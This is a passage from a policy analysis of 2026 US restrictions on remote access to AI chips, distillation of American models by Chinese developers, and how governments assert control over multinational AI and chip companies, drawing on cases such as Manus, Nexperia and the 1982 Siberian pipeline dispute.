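A separate part of the rule requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. According to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), customers with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. In time this should move more of the region's computing power to operators that Washington already governs. The Financial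 Times reported that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Asian countries.

Data centres already supplying this much computing to Chinese companies had 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. BIS confirmed in guidance on 1 December that the deadline is 17 February 2027, according to VOA (2026). Much of the existing rented computing can continue until then, so the rule's main effects had not yet appeared in early December.

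Some of the rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority to license a foreign company's computing service, particularly since the bureau had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which is still not law. BIS has clear authority to attach conditions to chips when they are sold, but a weaker claim over an operator that bought its chips years ago.

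BIS also maintains that renting was already illegal under the 2023 rule wherever a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it wants violators to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the interim rule's assertions about past arrangements "significant but contestable". A Malaysian operator that relied on the bureau's published advice might reasonably feel cheated.

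The rule does not cover chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. Moonshot could therefore train its next model in Virginia without breaking it. This may make sense, since American officials could monitor and cut off a customer in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor.

The politics behind the rule were also unusual. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was split over issuing the rule. Foreign governments have reason to consider this when judging how long the policy will last.

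### Distillation

Chinese developers have also relied on American companies for training data through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If the stronger model shows its reasoning, the developer can copy that too. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American developers object when outsiders distil their models without permission.

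Distillation is most useful in post-training, when developers teach a model to perform particular tasks well. Pretraining, the earlier stage that builds the model's basic abilities, needs far more text. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be about 200 billion tokens, or about 1 percent of the roughly 15 trillion on which Meta pretrained its Llama 3 models. However, the answers are much more useful per word than ordinary web pages.

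OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and links part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model, telling a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from changes to the model's architecture. That answer does not rule out that Moonshot has used distillation. Z.ai did not respond when Reuters asked about its delayed model and the distillation claims.

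The accusers are competitors, and outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's logs, but there is some independent support for the accusations. GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models learn from the answers of ChatGPT and other American systems. This makes it likely that the practice is common, but it doesn't establish how much the practice contributed to any one model.

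Defences against distillation work only if all the leading companies have them. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. A government with authority over all four developers could require the same protections from each.

### Delays in China

The most specific evidence that American measures are slowing Chinese developers is a Reuters report based on anonymous sources, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (a measure of its size). One source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation for the delay and said the new chip rule could push the release into early 2027 or later.

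Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person with knowledge of its operations said Moonshot expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, because data centres in China could not make up the shortfall. In that case, its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might arrive around mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and begun looking for capacity in Europe.

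GLM-5.5 was late before the November rule could have had much effect, so the rule can't be the original cause. Moonshot's delay is a forecast that assumes a complete cut-off, which may not happen. AI companies also miss release dates for ordinary reasons. In late November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a quarter of the size, which it says performs as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is true, a late flagship model matters less than it seems.

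The effects should also differ between companies. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the defences against distillation to hurt sooner, by slowing updates to existing models. He expects the loss of rented computing to hurt the large pretraining runs used to build new flagship models.

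Few Chinese companies seem to want the H200s they are now allowed to buy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips, though he thought those efforts were probably many years behind. Part of the explanation may simply be that companies able to rent Nvidia's newer chips in Indonesia have less reason to pay a surcharge for older ones. If so, orders should rise once the November rule takes full effect. If they stay low, China will have shown that it would rather accept a delay than depend on American supply.

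### Smuggling and Megaspeed

Smuggling weakens the controls further. About $1 billion worth of banned chips entered China over a few months in 2025, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. At perhaps $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 chips, or 33 times the November threshold. In December 2025 the Justice Department broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars, according to dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*.

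The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips worth billions. American officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it had diverted chips to China. In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for its sales records, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. American and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises that June and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive.

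The authorities had announced no charges by mid-November 2026. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reported that Megaspeed says it obeys American export law and that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November, 17 months after the inspection.

Washington needed Singapore's help for that inspection, but Singapore is applying its own laws. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country was examining whether Megaspeed had broken them, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Singaporean investigators had earlier released Alice Huang because they found no basis to prosecute her. Breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in Singapore, so the United States can more easily deny a company there new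 chips than punish the people who run it.

The case also affected Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an extramarital affair. The New York Times had reported a relationship between him and Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and said that American intelligence officials suspected her of working for China, which Beijing denies. The board reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. Trump said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that he had given the board assurances on national security, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO amid pressure from Trump, investors* (2026).

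Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia reinstates Huang as CEO, shares surge* reported that Nvidia has since set up a board committee on national security and export controls and started looking for a chief compliance officer. The company also faces Justice Department and securities investigations over matters that include alleged chip smuggling, while the same government vouches for its chief executive. Much of the enforcement depends on what Nvidia knows about its customers, so the government would find it hard to sustain a long dispute with the company.

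### Huawei's chips and the case against denial

Critics argue that withholding chips from China helps Chinese chipmakers advance, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, giving it the money and engineers' attention it needs to catch up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025), Jensen Huang called export controls a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent while Chinese rivals advanced. His company had billions of dollars in lost sales at stake. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025), an opinion piece, cited Z.ai, which produced a strong model half a year after Washington blacklisted it. But its main example of the model's efficiency was that it could run on eight H20s, which are Nvidia chips.

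The evidence on Huawei is mixed. The CloudMatrix 384 system it showed in 2025 beat a comparable Nvidia system on some measures, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. However, it used 384 chips to Nvidia's 72. China has spare electricity, so it can use less efficient machines if its factories can make enough chips.

Training models on Chinese chips has been harder. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. Meituan's success in 2026 shows that training on Chinese chips is now technically possible, but supply still seems to be a problem. Triolo says that China's industry struggles to provide enough computing for training, and Moonshot's source said the same about the company's needs. Triolo expects 2027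 to show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

Both sides of the dispute can be right about different periods. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but also expects China's switch to domestic chips to make it less vulnerable later. If so, denying China chips gains the United States time now but reduces its influence later. That suits a government working to Aschenbrenner's timetable better than one that wants a hold on China in 2035.

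Selling chips to keep China dependent has not clearly worked either. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 after Washington allowed them, and orders for the H200 are few. Some of China's distrust of American chips surely comes from the earlier bans, and nobody can say how fast Huawei would have grown without them. But China's drive to make its own chips now seems to persist whether American policy is strict or loose, which weakens the argument that looser rules would stop it.

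### Slowing a rival and winning its agreement

A delay has some value for safety because it lengthens American developers' lead, which they could choose to use for testing their systems. Meanwhile, the rival keeps developing under whatever rules its own government sets.

To get China to limit its AI development, Washington would have to tell Beijing what China could do to get the chips back. The November rule sets no such condition for China. BIS may grant licences case by case, but the rule does not link them to how a Chinese developer tests its models or how large it makes them. China loses the chips whether or not it agrees to limits, so the loss gives it no reason to agree. The loss does give China a reason to retaliate, for instance by withholding rare earths.

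In the same week that the rule took effect, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This was the closest the two governments came to a shared limit that month. Bessent presented it as separate from their competition over AI and did not describe it as a concession in return for chips. The chip restrictions may have made Beijing more willing to talk, but there is no public evidence that they did, and a promise about human involvement is easy to make because outsiders can hardly check whether it is kept.

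Washington comes closer to a real bargain with the five countries that now need licences for chips. BIS will consider how well each country's export controls work and how closely it cooperates with the bureau on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026). Malaysia can therefore improve its chances of getting chips by policing its data centres. American officials can check whether it does, but this concession helps to keep chips from China. Under proposals to offer chips in return for safety rules, Malaysia would instead have to make a different concession, such as requiring outside testing of the models that its own companies train.

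## AI companies that operate in several countries

The November 2026 chip rule counts a Singapore company as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in Hangzhou, although Singapore's law treats it as Singaporean. Some AI companies are also hard to assign to one country. Google DeepMind runs its research from London but belongs to a Californian company. Manus, which makes AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), had Chinese founders, a Singapore base and, for a few months, an American owner. When several governments can claim authority over a company, the home government's orders may conflict with another government's.

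### How a company gets a nationality

Governments mainly use three tests:

- Incorporation. Britain and the United States look first at where the founders registered the company.
- Real seat. Some European countries, traditionally including Germany, look at where managers actually run it. EU court rulings since 1999 have limited this test for companies that move within the EU.
- Control. In 1916 Britain's highest court held that a tyre company registered in England could count as an enemy because Germans controlled it.

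The leading international case on which country can bring a claim over harm to a company concerns Barcelona Traction, which supplied electricity in Catalonia but was registered in Toronto in 1911. A Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. Belgium, which said that Belgians owned 88 percent of the shares, later sued Spain on behalf of those shareholders. In 1970 the International Court of Justice rejected the claim by 15 votes to one, holding that the right to bring it belonged to Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office. The judges reasoned that otherwise every country whose citizens held some shares might bring its own claim, and that shares often change hands.

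Under this rule, Anthropic would stay American even if Norwegian funds bought most of its shares. But the judgment settles only who may bring an international claim for harm to a company. Governments can still use other tests of a company's nationality in their own laws, and they tend to choose the one that suits their purpose.

A subsidiary is a separate legal person with the nationality of the country where it is registered, even if a foreign parent owns every share. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held that the New York subsidiary of Sumitomo, a Japanese trading company, was American, so it couldn't defend itself against a discrimination claim by relying on a treaty that let Japanese companies choose their own executives. A branch, by contrast, is legally part of the company that opened it.

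A home government can try to control a company's foreign subsidiary in two ways. It can apply its law to the subsidiary directly, as American sanctions on Cuba and Iran do for foreign companies that Americans own or control, though most other American sanctions cover only American companies and their foreign branches. It can also order the parent company to act, since the parent can replace the subsidiary's directors. In both cases, the subsidiary must still obey local law. In 1982, when Washington wanted to stop a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told subsidiaries of American companies to keep supplying it.

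### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic is very much an American company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for a public sale of shares, lists Delaware as its place of incorporation and San Francisco as its head office. After the sale, its seven founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, while a trust of people with no financial stake will choose most of the directors. Some shares, held mainly by business partners, carry no votes. A foreign investor could therefore own a large part of Anthropic without being able to direct it.

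Anthropic's foreign presence is small compared with its presence in the United States. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* reports that the company had about 200 employees in Britain in April 2026, and Mediafax's *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic* adds that 60 of them were researchers. OpenAI has promised to make London its largest research centre outside the United States.

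Google DeepMind is a harder case because its headquarters are in London but its owner is American. Google bought DeepMind, then a start-up, in 2014, and the division now builds the Gemini models. Its British company is a legal person under English law, and its directors must obey that law. But Alphabet, Google's parent, owns it, and in 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had turned down DeepMind's requests for a more independent legal structure. Britain couldn't undo the sale now. Its National Security and Investment Act lets ministers block or reverse takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI, but doesn't cover those completed before November 2020.

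The table shows what each government could do to an American developer with an office and rented servers in Britain.

| | American government | British government |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Order the parent to withhold them, or require a licence before they leave the country | Seize copies stored in Britain, with a court's permission |
| Staff | Refuse visas, and limit some kinds of work that Americans do abroad | Grant or refuse visas, and question or prosecute people in Britain |
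| Servers | Block new chips, and give orders to American operators | Enter the building, or cut its power |
| Contracts | Exclude the company from federal work, and pressure its American suppliers | Exclude the company from British public work |
| Investors | Review foreign stakes, and police share sales in the United States | Review purchases of British companies |

Which government can control a model's weights depends more on where the weights are stored than on where the company has its offices. If researchers in London log in to a model stored in Virginia, the American parent company can end their access within minutes, and British officials have no copy to seize. If a complete copy is on a server in Kent, the British government could take control of it, and American officials would have to ask for it back.

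Control over staff works differently because people can leave. The American government has power over foreigners who want to work in California. Anthropic listed visa decisions that might affect its employees among the risks to its business, alongside investigations and selective enforcement, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. But the more a home government uses that power, the more attractive a London office becomes to the people it keeps out. The June 2026 order briefly excluded Anthropic's foreign employees in a similar way, by barring them from the company's newest models.

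### What it would take to leave

Britain tried to use Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon to attract more of the company's business. In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the government had drawn up proposals for Anthropic, ranging from a larger London office to listing its shares in both London and the United States. According to The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*, officials planned to present them when Dario Amodei visited in late May. London's mayor also wrote to Amodei to invite the company to move to the city. The government's reported proposals did not include moving the headquarters.

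The offer did little to weaken Washington's control. When the export order came in June, Keir Starmer's government asked for a British exemption. Washington's answer was "zero chance", according to *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's October filing mentions a listing only on Nasdaq, the American exchange. Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* reports that the company used a loophole to reach small British investors, and that lawyers fear other companies will see less reason to list in London.

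By December 2026, no leading American developer had moved its headquarters abroad. Companies more often threaten to leave host countries. Sam Altman said in May 2023 that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later said it had no plans to leave.

An American company could try to escape its government's control by moving its headquarters abroad, but American tax law discourages this. If the old shareholders keep at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent and the group does little business in its new country, the United States continues to tax the parent as an American company. The company would also still have to obey American law wherever it operated in the United States, as a British Anthropic would if it served customers from data centres in Virginia.

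Training abroad would help only if the company could get chips. *Nscale eyes second $45bn deal with Anthropic after Microsoft setback* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Anthropic is in talks with the British firm Nscale over a second computing contract worth $45 billion. But a British operator that buys Nvidia chips depends on continued supply from a company under American authority. The Biden administration's abandoned Diffusion Rule would also have controlled some model weights because they were trained on such chips, wherever the training took place. Without that rule, American officials have less authority over a model trained in London than over the chips used to train it.

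A quicker route is for the American parent to license its model to an affiliate in Britain and send it the weights to run on its own servers. The US government could stop this with an "is informed" letter if it acted before the transfer. Afterwards, the affiliate could keep running the model even if the parent was ordered to cut it off. Without updates from the parent, though, the affiliate's model would soon fall behind, so this route is better suited to a company that wants to keep serving customers than to one that wants to stay at the frontier.

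Finally, founders and researchers could resign and start again in another country. The United States rarely stops its citizens from travelling, and California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable. Export rules limit what Americans may do abroad to support certain weapons and China's advanced chip industry, but they don't bar Americans from building a language model in London. People who left would take their knowledge, but not the company's model weights, customers or computing power.

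Money is the largest obstacle to all of this. Anthropic told bankers that it hoped to raise $69.3 billion from its share sale, but it withdrew the pricing details in November because some of its figures were wrong (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic retracts $69bn IPO plans after sending inaccurate figures to banks*). It has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). The SpaceXAI contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. At that rate, the £40 million budget of the British government's new AI research laboratory would pay for about 12 hours. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

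Anthropic depends on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. All four are American. If Anthropic tried to move abroad, the US government could try to stop it by putting pressure on these suppliers instead of on Anthropic itself.

### Manus

Manus moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese government still exercised authority over it by blocking its sale to Meta. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After the American investment firm Benchmark led a funding round, the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Being based there helped it get around American controls on investment and technology and use models from OpenAI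 and Anthropic, according to Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü*. In December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of Manus in January 2026. In March they barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and in April China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to cancel the deal. By then Meta had completed the purchase and built some of Manus's technology into its products.

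Registration in Singapore didn't protect Manus from Beijing's authority. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says that Beijing based its authority on where engineers had created the technology, and that Chinese officials call such relocations "Singapore washing". Accounts differ on how much of the company was still in China. IBTimes UK, citing The New York Times, says that its development teams were in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale, while *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that the company had laid off staff in China when it moved. If the layoffs were nearly complete, Beijing's claim depended mostly on the company's past work in China, and almost any company with Chinese origins could face the same treatment.

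Meta and Manus reversed their deal, although many people had doubted that the order would work. A person familiar with the commission's thinking had told the Financial Times that a finished deal is hard to reverse, and that the order was mainly a warning and a bargaining chip before a meeting between Xi and Trump. In June Meta blocked Manus's staff from its internal data, and in August Manus told users that it was returning to independence "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Manus deleted some of the data that users had created under Meta's ownership.

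Manus's founders and earlier investors bought the company back from Meta, according to Exame's *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta* (2026). On 8 October, Manus announced more than $500 million in new funding. The named investors, including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, all do much of their business in China. In June, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) had reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

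Beijing didn't need authority over the Singapore company to get this result, because two of the founders and some of the investors were in China. Meta also risked losing revenue from Chinese advertisers, who provided about a tenth of its total in 2024. Its social networks are blocked in China, but these advertisers use them to reach customers elsewhere. The companies haven't said which of these pressures mattered most.

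An American president would find parts of this hard to copy. He could review and block a foreign purchase of an American developer, but he couldn't easily stop its founders from travelling during the review. Duncan Clark, an investment adviser quoted by IBTimes UK, concluded that founders now know "if you start in China, you stay in China", so Beijing's success may lead some to start their companies elsewhere.

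### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products in several countries. It is based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and is owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. At the end of September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give itself a veto over the company's major decisions, because it feared that Wingtech would move technology to China. A week later the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed the votes attached to Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator.

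The United States also had a part in this. It had blacklisted Nexperia's parent company, Wingtech, in 2024 and was preparing to extend the blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. According to documents that the Amsterdam court released in October 2025, American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly need a new chief executive to get an exemption.

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which had handled about 70 percent of the company's shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Honda stopped production of some cars. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Beijing lifted the ban after Trump and Xi met in late October, and that the Dutch government gave up its powers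 over Nexperia in November as a "show of goodwill".

The court didn't withdraw its own measures, and the company stayed split. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries had stopped taking instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen in October 2025 and begun qualifying Chinese suppliers of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. In August 2026, at Wingtech's request, a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's shares in five Chinese companies until August 2029 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*, 2026). Nexperia in turn is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

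On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere in Nexperia and to withdraw some of its claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the order had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials are looking for investors who might buy a stake in Nexperia. By early December they had not settled who would own the company.

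Both sides have lost heavily. Nexperia recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion, more than half of its 2025 revenue, after losing control of its Chinese subsidiaries, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's sales in the first half of 2026 were more than 90 percent lower than a year earlier.

Legally, the Dutch company still owns the Chinese subsidiaries and Wingtech still owns the Dutch company, but in practice each government gained control of the part on its own territory. Owners rely on courts and officials to enforce their rights, so shares give little control over a factory once the courts and officials in its country stop recognising orders from the other country.

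### What a foreign office changes

Britain could in principle do to Google DeepMind what the Netherlands did to Nexperia. It would get the building, the British company and any researchers willing to stay. It would also get a working frontier model only if the weights and enough computing power were in Britain when it acted, because Google could cut off access to everything stored elsewhere almost immediately.

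An AI company would also split differently from a chip maker. A factory is in one place, so each half of Nexperia lost the use of the factories the other kept. Model weights can be copied, so splitting an AI developer might leave two companies with the same model, under two governments. For a home government trying to limit dangerous AI, that would be worse than losing the use of a factory, because it would have one more developer to persuade.

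This danger looks small for Anthropic, whose leadership, main suppliers and planned listing are all American. It is larger for Google DeepMind, and would grow for any developer that put its researchers, weights and servers together in one foreign country. A home government that wanted to keep control might therefore want to limit complete copies of frontier models abroad, even in friendly countries, without restricting ordinary offices.

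A company's offices abroad also extend its home government's reach. Suppose Congress capped the size of training runs and applied the cap to every company that Americans control. Alphabet would have to follow it in London, and as long as Britain didn't object, the cap would apply there without a treaty. Few governments would oppose the cap just so an American subsidiary could train a more dangerous model, but they might object if it seemed designed to keep their own researchers behind.

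A government can more easily use its authority over a multinational company to stop something than to get something done. The Chinese government could stop the sale of Manus. The Dutch government could stop Wingtech from running Nexperia, but it couldn't make Nexperia's plant in Dongguan take orders from the head office in Nijmegen. A cap on training mostly requires companies to stop doing something, so American ownership would help the US government enforce one, though not against Moonshot or Mistral, which have no American parent company.

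## How foreign governments can resist or bargain back

An American cap on training runs would bind Google DeepMind in London only as long as the British government tolerated it. In 1982, European governments backed companies on their territory that ignored an American order, and President Reagan withdrew it within five months. Governments have much less leverage over hosted AI, so those that object to American control in 2026 rely more on their own markets, on materials that Americans need, and on plans to depend less on the United States.

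### The Siberian pipeline

In December 1981 Poland's government declared martial law and arrested the leaders of the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and decided to delay a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. West European countries were lending $10 to $15 billion for the pipeline, and their companies were doing much of the work with American parts and designs, according to a 1993 report for the Institut de Droit International, an association of international lawyers.

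Reagan's first ban covered exports from the United States, so General Electric could not ship the patented rotors that European companies needed for their compressors (Congressional Research Service 1982). European governments disliked the ban but made no legal complaint, because Washington was controlling American goods on American territory.

On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to equipment made abroad by companies that Americans owned or controlled, or by companies that used American technology under licence. The State Department had advised against this. It thought the legal authority over licensees was "murky" and expected the extension to be "extremely divisive", according to a declassified CIA paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions*.

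The European Communities' *Comments on the U.S. Regulations Concerning Trade with the U.S.S.R* (1982) argued that Washington could not claim jurisdiction over a company registered in France on the basis of territory or nationality, because the company was neither on American territory nor American. On nationality, the Communities cited the Barcelona Traction judgment, although it dealt only with international claims. They also rejected any jurisdiction based on technology licences, because "goods and technology do not have any nationality". Finally, they pointed out that Washington was asking Europeans to take part in its boycott while American law forbade American companies to help with other countries' boycotts.

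France and Britain then acted on the objection. France requisitioned the services of Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texan company Dresser Industries, and threatened criminal penalties if it did not deliver its compressors. Britain's trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, used a 1980 law to forbid four companies to comply with the embargo. He told the House of Lords that many jobs were at risk, and complained that the United States was still selling the Soviet Union large quantities of grain while its allies bore most of the burden of the sanctions (Hansard, 1982).

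On 26 August Dresser France shipped three compressors to Riga, in Soviet Latvia. Appleton (1984) writes in *Dresser Industries* that the US Commerce Department asked for a penalty two hours after the ship sailed and got it the same day. The penalty barred Dresser France from any trade in American exports, though the department soon narrowed the ban to oil and gas. Similar penalties followed for companies in Italy, Britain and West Germany. American officials also accused Dresser France of encouraging the French order that it was using as its defence.

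In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the district court in The Hague ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American company to fulfill a contract despite an American embargo. Sensor had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, devices that pick up vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, Sensor then said it had to respect the embargo, and the buyer sued. The court held that Sensor was Dutch regardless of who owned its shares, and that sending geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union did no direct or unlawful harm in the United States.

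By October NATO's foreign ministers agreed that the dispute should end quickly, according to Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982). Reagan lifted the controls on 13 November. According to the Institut de Droit International report, the main allies raised the pipeline first whenever the American secretary of state wanted to discuss anything with them. American businesses strongly opposed the controls, and resolutions in both houses of Congress called for repeal. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had just died and Poland had released Solidarity's leader, which made it easier for Reagan to back down. According to the report, it is uncertain how the conflict would have gone without those events, so European resistance probably deserves much but not all of the credit.

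### What carries over to hosted AI

France could defy Washington because the compressors and the workers who could ship them were in France. But although all the European firms had licences from General Electric, only the French company Alsthom had the equipment to make the rotors, according to another briefing from the Congressional Research Service (1982). No European company had a comparable ability to produce Fable 5. European data centres may well run copies of American models, but American companies control those copies and can delete them in minutes.

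| | Pipeline controls of June 1982 | Anthropic order of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Equipment made in European factories | Models on servers that American companies control |
| Who could supply it anyway | The factories, with their governments' backing | Nobody outside Anthropic and its suppliers |
| Ground that Washington gave | Foreign policy | National security |
| Who faced penalties | European companies | Anthropic |
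| Duration | Five months | 18 days |

The order of June 2026 is therefore closer to Reagan's first ban, which European governments accepted as lawful, than to the extension they opposed. The main European arguments of 1982 don't help against an order to a Californian company about its own servers, but they fit the chip rules better. A licence requirement for a Malaysian operator that bought its Nvidia chips years ago treats the chips as permanently American, an idea the European Communities rejected.

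Governments have mostly gone along with the chip rules, partly because their companies would comply. In 1982, by contrast, several European companies were willing to ship and accept the penalty. Companies that do more business in America may obey before their governments decide how to respond. When Congress passed sanctions in 2019 against ships laying Russian gas pipelines, the threat alone led the Dutch-Swiss company Allseas to stop work on Nord Stream 2 "almost overnight" (Voetelink 2022).

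Offending allies would be politically damaging in a dispute over AI, too. An American president who cut off European hospitals from AI would hear about it at every meeting, as Reagan's secretary of state did during the Dresser France dispute. Resistance also depends on the type of demand. The Institut de Droit International report argues that a tax or a reporting duty on Dresser France would have caused no such conflict, because it would not have overridden a French decision about trade with Moscow. On that reasoning, an American law that made Google DeepMind report its training runs in London should meet less resistance than one that told it which countries to sell to.

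### Blocking laws

Lord Cockfield's order was an early use of a blocking law, which forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. The EU adopted its own in 1996, after Congress threatened foreign companies that did business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. It has three main parts:

- EU companies may not comply with the American laws listed in an annex unless the European Commission gives them permission.
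- European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.
- A company that suffers losses because someone applied those laws can sue to recover them.

The EU added Trump's 2018 sanctions on Iran that August to the annex of its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with the US sanctions it lists. Large companies left Iran anyway, including the French oil company Total. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Companies could sensibly risk a fine in one European country to avoid losing the American market. It is also hard to prove that a company left because of sanctions and not because business in Iran had become unprofitable.

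In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice made the law somewhat stricter. Telekom Deutschland had ended its phone and internet contracts with the Hamburg branch of an Iranian bank without giving a reason. The court held that if the evidence suggests a company is obeying the listed American sanctions, the company must show that it had another motive. But it also let national courts consider how much the company would lose by defying the sanctions, which gives the companies most exposed to American penalties the strongest case for being excused. Telekom's parent group, for example, made about half its sales in the United States.

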